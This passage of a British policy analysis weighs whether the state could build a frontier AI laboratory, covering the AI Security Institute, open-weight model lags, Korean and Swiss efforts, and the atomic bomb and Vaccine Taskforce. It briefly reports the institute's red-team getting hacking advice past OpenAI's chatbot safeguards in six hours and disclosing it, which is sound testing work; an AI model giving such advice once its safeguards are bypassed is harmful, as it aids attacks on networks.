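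To recruit the staff below them, the institute needed an exemption from the normal rules. The civil service must usually hire through open competition, which is slow. The institute's candidates were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can by law exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. After the institute approached it in 2024, the Commission tried out "Class Approvals", which in effect approve a type of job in advance. The institute could then hire a small number of people if it gave them several technical and behavioural interviews and reported back. When the reports were satisfactory, the Commission raised the number. It has since let other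 organisations use the same method, so a new public laboratory could probably use it too.

Hiring can still be slow. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists a screening interview, a take-home test, two further interviews and a conversation with senior leaders. The successful candidate then needs security clearance, for which people should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. That could rule out many researchers in California, including British ones.

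Most of the institute's pay offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the civil service base salary of £74,605. In June the institute offered a new director between £100,000 and £162,500, according to *Director AISI*, so the person in charge could earn less than some of the researchers. Even £145,000 is less than a third of DeepMind's estimated staff costs per person in London. The Star reported that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty".

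The institute seems to expect many of them to leave within a few years. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* shows that many of the department's appointments without open competition were short-term technical hires for the institute. The head of testing, for example, was appointed in April 2025 for 24 months, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025).

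Its directors have not stayed long either. Ilott was promoted in August 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. A testing body can probably cope with this turnover, because many of its projects are short. A frontier lab would suffer more, because much of the knowledge needed to run a large training system exists only in the heads of people who have done it.

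### What the testers have found

The institute had £360 million of government backing by May 2026, and HM Treasury added £120 million in October. Neither figure is an annual budget, but the institute is well funded for a body that tests models. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

Its cybersecurity team builds "cyber ranges", practice networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One test is a 32-step attack on a company's network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 the team found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Designing such a test takes expertise, because the testers have to know how a professional would break in and be able to tell how far the model got. Another team tries to get around the safeguards that stop models helping criminals. This team needed about six hours to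 get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and then shared its results with OpenAI so that the company could fix the problem.

The AI Security Institute also compared open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tasks. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This matters for British policy because a country that downloaded those models would have been about half a year behind the leaders in cybersecurity, without training anything. The comparison covers only one kind of work, so it is weak evidence of how well the models would handle other tasks, such as work with patient records.

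Outsiders rate the institute highly. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and that several of them use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. The institute can also work fast. It had early access to Mythos Preview and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

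### Why testing is easier than building

The institute is strong evidence that the British state can move fast enough and pay well enough to attract serious AI researchers. It has also survived two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party, which many government projects do not.

The same people might not join a state laboratory on the same pay. The institute can offer them the chance to study several companies' unreleased models and then brief ministers about them, which no AI company can. Its job advertisement also promises freedom from "product pressure". A British developer some months behind the frontier would offer researchers a less advanced version of the work they could do at Anthropic, for a fraction of the money. Some would still come because they wanted Britain to have its own model, but we can't estimate how many from the institute's recruitment record.

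Testing models is also different work from developing them. Testers start with a finished model, and if a test goes wrong they can fix it and try again the next day. Developers may have to decide whether to abandon a training run that has already cost millions. Companies do not tell the institute how they train their best models, so its staff cannot learn the methods on the job. Those who came from frontier labs know a good deal about training, but their knowledge is going out of date.

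The institute has also not had to sell anything or spend money on a large scale. Anthropic's annual research bill is about 40 times the £360 million. An organisation of 200 people can rely on a few good managers and a friendly regulator, but a laboratory spending billions would need people who could negotiate decade-long contracts for chips and power, and turn a model into a service that a hospital could use every day. The institute's record doesn't show whether the state could find such people.

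If the institute itself started building a competing model, it could lose access to the companies' unreleased models. It has no legal right to see them and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, relies on the companies' goodwill. The White House's request in September disrupted that access for 17 days, and the companies would have a good commercial reason to shut out a competitor for much longer. A separate laboratory would avoid this conflict, but would probably try to hire some of the institute's best people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already worry about overstretching the technical staff, and don't even want the institute to take charge of introducing AI into public services.

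### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham's reorganisation abolished the science and technology department, which had housed the institute. Kanishka Narayan, now an AI minister with a seat at cabinet, works in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Computer Weekly.

On 24 July Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in another new body, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The institute moved there as well. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the Taskforce the job of directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and getting public services to use AI. Unlike its 2023 predecessor, the Taskforce has no explicit instruction to develop sovereign capabilities.

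The new arrangement puts AI much closer to the prime minister, but it is not obvious who is in charge. Patrick Vallance, the former science minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports to Burnham, but he also chairs a programme to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge. Narayan "will lead" the Taskforce, which reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, and sits in an office with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state. In August Ilott became director general, to lead it day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Hogarth's position in 2023 was simpler. Ilott's appointment is more encouraging, because he has already built an unusual AI body inside the civil service.

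Outsiders can't easily tell what the Taskforce itself has done since. In September Leung became its security adviser and the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government's other announcements that autumn were mostly about safety. In October Narayan gave the institute a leading part in developing technical standards and promised to legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 next year (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

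Four months is too short to judge the Taskforce. But its remit is far broader than that of the Vaccine Taskforce, the model that ministers cite, and nothing it has done in public suggests that Britain will build a frontier model. Burnham's warnings may make one less likely. He fears that AI is close to improving itself without human direction, and it would be awkward to warn other countries of this while funding another competitor. An advocate of a national laboratory could reply that the leading companies would take Britain's views on safety more seriously if it had its own frontier model.

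### What auditors have found elsewhere in government

The institute is a small exception in a state with a poor record on technology. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that 58 critical government IT systems had significant gaps in their defences. Departments also had at least 228 outdated systems and did not know how vulnerable they were. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that an estimated 28% of central government systems were outdated. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

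These weaknesses may have contributed to an attack in November 2026 on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. He ordered a rapid review of every department's defences.

Large projects have gone badly too. The Emergency Services Network, a communications system for the police, fire and ambulance services, was supposed to replace their old radios by the end of 2019. When the National Audit Office reviewed it in 2023, the Home Office had spent about £2 billion and did not expect to finish before 2029.

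None of this closely matches the task of building a frontier laboratory. The Home Office has to replace a system that emergency crews rely on constantly, whereas a laboratory can start from nothing, as the Isambard-AI team did. The auditors' findings are more worrying for a fallback model, which would have to work with the government's existing tax, benefit and health systems if foreign access stopped. Many of these systems are old and badly connected, so integrating the model with them would be harder than downloading its weights and finding enough chips.

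A programme aiming to match the frontier could avoid most of those old systems, but it would need contracts many times larger than the Emergency Services Network's and would have to avoid delays anywhere near as long. If it finished a year late, it would probably be further behind the American leaders than the free Chinese models are now.

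## Models built for less in China, South Korea and Switzerland

In early December 2026 the best model that anyone could download was Chinese, and it was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. South Korea's government had spent over a year backing national models that fell well short of its target. Swiss universities had trained a model, Apertus, with about £7 million of computing, but it was more than a year behind when they released it. Money explains only part of the difference in quality between these models. Apertus took about twice as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came out eight months earlier and was much better.

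### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. When it released V3 in December 2024, it reported in a technical paper that the final training had taken about 2.8 million GPU hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Isambard-AI supplies that many GPU hours in three weeks.

The low figure reflects real savings. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Training costs depend on the parameters in use, so with 14.8 trillion tokens of text the run needed:

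6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a weaker model from the year before. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. It used Nvidia H800 chips, which have slower connections than the standard version because of American export controls, so its engineers rewrote the software that moves data between chips.

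But the $5.6 million covers only the rent for the chips used in the final training run. DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting the data. The final run used 2,048 chips for eight weeks, and renting the same chips for a year of experiments would have cost $36 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the answers of another DeepSeek model, which cost money to develop. A government would therefore need more than $5.6 million to develop a model like V3.

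DeepSeek's V3 was 9.8 months behind the frontier when it was released, the widest gap in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open-weight models.

DeepSeek narrowed the gap within weeks. In January 2025 it released R1, which it made by giving V3 more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It later put the computing cost of that extra training at $294,000. R1 matched the level OpenAI had reached 130 days earlier with o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The two lags come from different indexes, so the gap may have narrowed less than they suggest. Still, OpenAI had shown that a new kind of training worked, and a competent developer that already had a good model could copy the idea cheaply.

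### Three months behind, by one measure

Moonshot AI, a privately funded start-up in Beijing, now makes the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Moonshot therefore had to pay for only the later stages of training to upgrade it.

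In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how far Kimi was behind publicly available closed models, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December, Kimi's score was 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic had meanwhile raised the top score to 368 with Fable 5.2.

The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, but it grew by a day every day after that because Kimi stayed the same. A country that relied on downloads would therefore be about two months behind just after a good release, and would fall further behind until the next one.

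Kimi did better on a different index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that, at launch, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on its main index, two more than Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi was second in the world on that index for a time. Each index averages a different set of tests, so, for example, a model that is unusually good at programming will do better on an index with many programming tests.

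Averages over many releases are probably a better guide than either result. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on its index since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Four months is also at the low end of what the AI Security Institute found in cybersecurity.

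There is little sign that the gap is about to disappear. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index, which implied that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Raschka calculated a gap of 93 days for the same date. Dborin did not believe his own forecast. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) repeats the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks, on which the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Dborin had no commercial reason to play down the progress of open-weight models, because he is a founder of Doubleword, a British company that sells services based on them and later won a contract to supply them to the government.

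### Why the real gap is larger

Public tests make followers look better than they are. Developers can tune their models to the published questions, or the questions can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Also, once the leaders score close to 100% on a test, a follower can match their scores without matching their ability. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, therefore judges each period by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

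All these methods compare models that people outside the companies can use or test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview two months before Fable 5 went on general sale. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 for two months before release, Kimi was about five months behind Anthropic's researchers in December. The correction for private models should not be too large, because Moonshot must also have had Kimi for a while before launching it.

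For most uses only the public gap matters, because British companies cannot use Anthropic's private models. If AI speeds up its own development, the private gap matters too, because a developer that looks three months behind may be falling further behind.

### Which shortcuts Britain could take

A follower can start with what others have published. DeepSeek described V3's design and training in detail, and British engineers are free to use those methods. They can also download the weights of a Chinese model and train it further, within the terms of its licence. If ministers did not trust Chinese weights, the best American alternative would be Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind. But the leading American companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so a team that relied on published work would mostly learn from other followers.

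Engineers and researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed can save a new laboratory months of work. Britain could lawfully hire engineers from Anthropic or DeepMind, provided they left behind their former employer's code, data and confidential results.

The most contentious shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company sends the better model many problems, records its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers through reinforcement learning. American companies' terms of use forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

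A British public body could not distil American companies' models without permission. Doing so would break a contract and could end the AI Security Institute's early access to those companies' models. The body could ask for permission, which the companies would be unlikely to give a competitor, or distil open-weight models whose licences allow it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly does. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's performance comes from American models' outputs. If much of it does, a law-abiding British programme with the same money and skill would end up more than three months behind.

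Any developer can use better designs, cleaner data and faster chips to reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability, which is how DeepSeek could beat GPT-4 with a sixth of the computation. These gains do much less to reduce the cost of staying three months behind the leading models, because those models keep improving.

Some advantages may be hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users. A company that gives away its weights does not see how most people use them, and a state laboratory with few users would also get little feedback. Interconnects also argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". This would help explain why customers still pay for closed models when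 open ones are cheaper. Kimi, for example, launched at half the price of Opus 5.5.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has tried to build competitive models with public support, whereas China's companies relied mostly on private money. In June 2025 its government launched a contest to build national foundation models. The models had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Officials chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages.

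The government eliminated two teams in January 2026, including the one led by Naver Cloud, part of the company behind the country's best-known search engine. Motif Technologies, a start-up, replaced them. In August the government eliminated Motif too, leaving teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

Motif had the best benchmark result of the four, scoring 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry said the model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded another 35 and users 25, and officials said Motif's model was less usable and less widely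 applicable than the others. Some people suspected that a team had tuned its model to the tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

Motif objected and asked to see the detailed scores, but it was still out of the contest at the end of September. The government's choice was defensible if it wanted models that Korean firms would use soon, but odd for a contest whose target was based on the performance of the world's best models.

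The surviving teams missed the target of 95% of the leader's score. Upstage scored 37, less than 80% of the 47 with which Motif had already come tenth. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon admitted that the contest's evaluation system was also behind global standards.

A shortage of chips for the final training run does not explain the result. Each team had around 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the government raised this to about 1,000 for the second half. Over six months, 1,000 chips supply 4.4 million GPU hours. That is more than DeepSeek used for V3's final run, and the B200 is much faster than the chips DeepSeek used. Officials valued the six-month supply at about 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. This is nearly $7 per GPU hour, more than three times the illustrative rent of $2, so governments in a hurry seem to pay high prices for short rentals, as Anthropic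 does.

The Korean teams could probably have beaten the original V3, but by August 2026 V3 was 20 months old and the leaders had far more compute for experiments. Splitting the chips among four teams added to the Korean teams' disadvantage, because each had to repeat much of the others' work. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung asked companies and experts whether giving each team more chips would close the gap, and they commonly answered that the government had to concentrate its resources, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*.

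### Korea's second attempt

The government has now decided to do that in a separate frontier project, due to start in March 2027. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion or £2.6 billion) in return for shares, possibly through a new company, and private investors must match that amount. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reported that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the remaining 800 billion would buy training data. On 2 December the National Assembly approved a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI. About half of that, 4.6 trillion, is for chips, data and people to develop a top-level domestic model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

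The chips work out at nearly $290,000 each, more than five times what Bristol paid per chip, but they are two generations newer and the sum presumably covers much of the equipment around them. The government expects its 800 billion won for data to buy about a trillion high-quality tokens, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. At that price, a book-length text of 100,000 words would cost nearly $80. A British programme that paid for its data, instead of taking it from the internet and risking copyright disputes, should expect similar costs.

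Ryu called it unrealistic for Korea to compete with American companies as an equal, and hopes the new project will produce a model nearly as good as the best Chinese open ones. Korea is spending £2.6 billion of public money on the project and seeking the same amount from investors. The public money would pay for about a month of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending.

If the project succeeds, South Korea will have a model close to what anyone can already download from Moonshot. The advantage over downloading one is that the country would have a team that could build the next model without Moonshot's help. Ministers also want the project to strengthen national security and help defend against cyberattacks, and they might not want to rely on Chinese models for that work.

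The original contest continues, with two finalists due in February, but its emphasis has moved to models for particular industries. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported doubts about running both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if there is one, leaving the other programme with little purpose. Another academic, Choi Kyoung-jin, complained that the government had not made its goal clear, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The politician Han Dong-hoon argued that American and Chinese models were already improving when the contest began, so their progress was a poor excuse for changing course.

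South Korea has set aside 250 billion won (about $185 million) to offer everyone in the country a chatbot based on domestic AI. Officials expect to rent about 2,000 B200 chips with the money and serve up to 10 million people a day.

### Apertus, a public model in the full sense

Switzerland's approach was the closest to a state-run laboratory. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano and released it in September 2025. The team trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both on about 15 trillion tokens. Mozilla notes that they published everything, including the data and the training code. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for such releases. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights but not the data, so outsiders can run their models but cannot rebuild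 them.

Every parameter in Apertus works on every token, so the larger version needed:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The run took about 6 million GPU hours. That would cost $12 million at $2 an hour, or £6.6 million at £1.10, which is what a GPU hour on Isambard-AI costs the public. As with DeepSeek, neither figure includes salaries or experiments. The Swiss machine, Alps, uses the same Nvidia chips as Isambard-AI but has about twice as many. Isambard-AI could have done the run in under seven weeks.

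On a set of general language tests, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. That was a good result for universities, but Meta had released its model 13 months earlier and already had a larger one. Apertus did worse in mathematics and programming, partly because its first version had little of the reinforcement learning that had helped R1. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month before Apertus. Apertus was therefore well over a year behind the leaders, and probably further behind on the tasks companies most want to pay for.

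The team had aims besides high scores. They included text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of it not in English, and removed pages from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect them. Both choices probably reduced the model's performance in English somewhat, but they don't explain the whole gap with DeepSeek, which did better with half the computation. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and, more importantly, engineers who had already built several models and worked on little else.

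### How the three compare with Britain

The table gives the main differences. The Korean sizes are those of the models that the three surviving teams entered in the first round.

| | China | South Korea | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | A hedge fund and private investors | Government for the chips, companies for much of the rest | Public bodies |
| Who built | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | Company-led teams, five at the start and three by August 2026 | Public universities |
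| Parameters | 671 billion (V3), 3 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 100 billion to 519 billion | 70 billion |
| How far behind | 9.8 months (V3), 93 days (Kimi) | Well short of 95% of the leaders' scores | Well over a year |

The most successful of these efforts were private, which should worry anyone who wants the British state to run one. DeepSeek and Moonshot could release a model, learn from it and begin another within months, without having to justify failed experiments to a parliament. Britain has no independent company with a similar record. The nearest equivalent is DeepMind, whose models belong to Google. But Britain can openly buy the best American chips, whereas Chinese companies face export controls, so a British company like DeepSeek would find it easier to get hardware than DeepSeek did.

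Korea has several companies that already train large models, including conglomerates rich enough to match public money. Its government has budgeted £2.6 billion to follow the leading developers, well above the £1.6 billion that Britain is investing in sovereign AI, although Korea's economy is about half the size of Britain's. None of the British money is earmarked for a model of this kind. Britain's advantage is its people, because London has more researchers with experience at a frontier lab than any Korean city. Britain also works in English, the language of most training data. Korea and Switzerland had to make an extra effort to serve their own languages, but this also gave them a reason to build something that American companies might neglect.

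Of the three countries, Switzerland would be the easiest for Britain to copy, because Britain already has the chips and could reuse the Swiss code. But the Swiss gave one team a large part of their best public supercomputer for months, while Britain divides Isambard-AI among a thousand projects. Repeating the Swiss project would train some engineers but have few other benefits, because better models are free to download. Whether a weaker British model would be useful if Britain were cut off from foreign AI depends on the services it would have to keep running.

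South Korea's frontier project will be a much better test of what Britain could achieve. Like Britain, South Korea is a democracy and an American ally, and it will start from behind and buy American chips with a few billion pounds of public money. If it gets close to the best Chinese models by 2028, a similar British programme will look realistic. Waiting for the result will save Britain money if the project fails, but if it succeeds, Britain will be starting two years later and competing with better models.

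## The British atomic bomb and the Covid Vaccine Taskforce

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, six years after the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets, and in 2020 a team of about 200 people bought five Covid vaccines before the British regulator had approved any of them. Both crash programmes are good evidence that the British state can do difficult things quickly. But the bomb's designers already knew that such a weapon worked, and the vaccine team bought vaccines that others had invented.

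*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) says that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now everywhere, and notes that a 2024 report to the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. Britain's own bomb project is a closer parallel for a British AGI programme, because Britain was trying to catch up with the Americans after they had stopped sharing nuclear information with it.

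### How Britain lost access

In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Others had assumed tons. They had time for the problem because, as enemy aliens, they could not work on secret projects such as radar. Britain was initially ahead of the United States, and did not reply when the Americans proposed a joint project in August 1941. Within a year the American effort was much larger than the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. The two projects merged in 1943, with Britain as the junior partner.

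President Roosevelt promised in 1944 that cooperation would continue after the war, but this did not bind his successor. The Americans could not find their copy of the agreement, apparently because someone had thought the codename Tube Alloys had to do with naval guns. In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum on cooperation. Five months later he told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that it did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant.

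Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. It stopped even allies from receiving "restricted data" on nuclear weapons, and British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier. The Act was strict partly because Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, was arrested that year.

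The 2026 restrictions on AI models were far milder and shorter, but Britain's informal understandings with Washington gave it little protection in either case. In 1946, the Americans badly needed uranium, and British investors controlled 30% of the company that owned the world's richest uranium mine, in the Belgian Congo. Congress still passed the Act, which suggests that a valuable British contribution to AI may not guarantee access.

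### Building the bomb anyway

Ministers approved much of the programme before they formally decided to make a bomb. In December 1945 a small cabinet committee agreed to build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, at an estimated cost of about £20 million. In October 1946 the committee was about to reject a uranium enrichment plant as too expensive when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late. Still annoyed at how his American counterpart had spoken to him, Bevin said, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs."

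On 8 January 1947 another small group of ministers approved the bomb itself. Attlee later explained that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation, and that NATO did not yet exist. Ministers also believed that a great power had to have such a weapon. They told Parliament about the decision in May 1948, in an indirect answer to a question they had arranged.

Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, ran the programme from the Ministry of Supply and could go straight to the prime minister. Christopher Hinton, an engineer from the chemicals company ICI, built the reactors and factories. William Penney designed the bomb. He had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane. The first reactor for making plutonium started up in October 1950. On 3 October 1952, Penney's team exploded a bomb aboard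 a frigate off the coast of Western Australia, five years and nine months after ministers had approved building one. Production was slow, and Britain still had only ten atomic bombs in 1955.

Attlee's government hid most of the cost from Parliament. Historians usually put it at about £100 million by October 1951, when Churchill returned to office and found out. If most of that was spent over five years, when Britain's annual national income averaged roughly £12.5 billion, then:

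£100 million ÷ 5 = £20 million a year

£20 million ÷ £12.5 billion = 0.16% of national income

The same share of today's £3 trillion or so economy would be £4.8 billion a year, a third of what Anthropic was spending on research in the first half of 2026. The American wartime project was much larger, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts it at 0.4% of American GDP. That share of Britain's GDP today would be £12 billion a year, still less than Anthropic's research spending.

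Britain was much poorer under Attlee than it is under Burnham. In early 1947 factories were closing for lack of coal. Britain could therefore pay for a far bigger AI programme than it has now, if ministers cared about AI as much as Bevin cared about the bomb. But they would have to defend the cost in public, because they could not hide a laboratory that needed gigawatts of electricity.

### What brought the Americans back

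British leaders hoped the 1952 test would impress the United States enough to restore cooperation, but it did not. A month later the Americans tested a hydrogen device, a much more powerful type of weapon, and Britain was years behind again. The cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too, and a British design worked in November 1957. On 3 July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, called "the Great Prize". It let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

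Britain's hydrogen bomb is the best historical evidence that an independent programme can win back American cooperation. The timing fits, and the United States had little reason to keep secrets from an ally that had worked them out for itself. But American interests had also changed. In March 1957, eight months before the successful test, President Eisenhower and Macmillan discussed stationing American missiles in Britain. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which alarmed Americans and made allies more valuable. France also built its own bomb, but its agreement with the United States is far less comprehensive. The hydrogen bomb probably helped, but Britain took twelve years to regain the cooperation it had lost, and had to match the newest type of American weapon to do so.

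The agreement did not make Britain independent either. Britain planned to buy an American missile called Skybolt for its bombers, but in 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt because its own forces no longer needed it. Macmillan had to arrange an emergency meeting with President Kennedy, and Britain got the Polaris submarine missile instead. The June 2026 cut-off was a similar accident. Leicht describes the allies who lost access as "mere collateral damage" of domestic American policy. Bargaining power does little to prevent a decision made without considering allies, though it can help afterwards, as it did with Polaris.

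A British frontier model would also give the United States less reason to cooperate than the British hydrogen bomb did. In the 1950s, an ally with its own bombs added to the West's defences against the Soviet Union, but a British model a few months behind Anthropic's would add little to what the United States already has. It would strengthen Britain's position mainly by reducing the harm if the United States cut off access to its models, and a fallback could provide much of the same protection.

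Britain might do better to offer things that American companies lack. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence suggest offering good sites and power for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. They also want Britain to develop technology for checking compliance with any future agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The second idea fits Britain's strengths better. They quote a Carnegie Endowment estimate that a 100 MW data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. Expertise does not guarantee access to models either, as the AI Security Institute found in September.

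### Buying vaccines before they worked

Ministers created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because they doubted that the civil service knew enough to secure vaccines quickly. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, became its chair in May and reported directly to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office now credits Patrick Vallance, chair of the new AI Taskforce, with leading the Vaccine Taskforce, but he was the government's chief scientific adviser at the time.

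By December the Taskforce had about 200 staff, 80 of them recruited from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). They began with a list of about 190 vaccines in development and removed those that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. They then assessed the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver what it promised, which reduced the list to 23. They prioritised 12 for detailed checks, and the government had signed contracts for five by 8 December.

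It bought several because nobody knew which would work. Suppose that each vaccine had a 30% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of five would succeed is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The real odds were worse, because vaccines that work in similar ways can fail for the same reason. In June officials put the chance of developing and delivering a successful vaccine on schedule at between 26% and 77%.

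The five contracts covered 267 million doses and cost £2.9 billion, of which the government agreed to pay £914 million upfront. If the vaccines failed, it could recover the full payment on only one contract and nothing on two. It also agreed to cover the companies' legal liabilities for side effects, with no limit in four of the five contracts. On the same day, the government advertised access to 357 million doses in *Government's Vaccines Taskforce has worked decisively and at great pace*, but 90 million depended on two agreements that were not yet binding.

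The Taskforce needed different rules to spend money this quickly. The Treasury let the business department spend up to £150 million on a single investment without Treasury approval, up from £70 million. A new panel of ministers considered larger proposals, and the department cut the time it spent checking them from four weeks to between seven and nine days. A frontier laboratory would need similar freedom to order chips before they went out of date.

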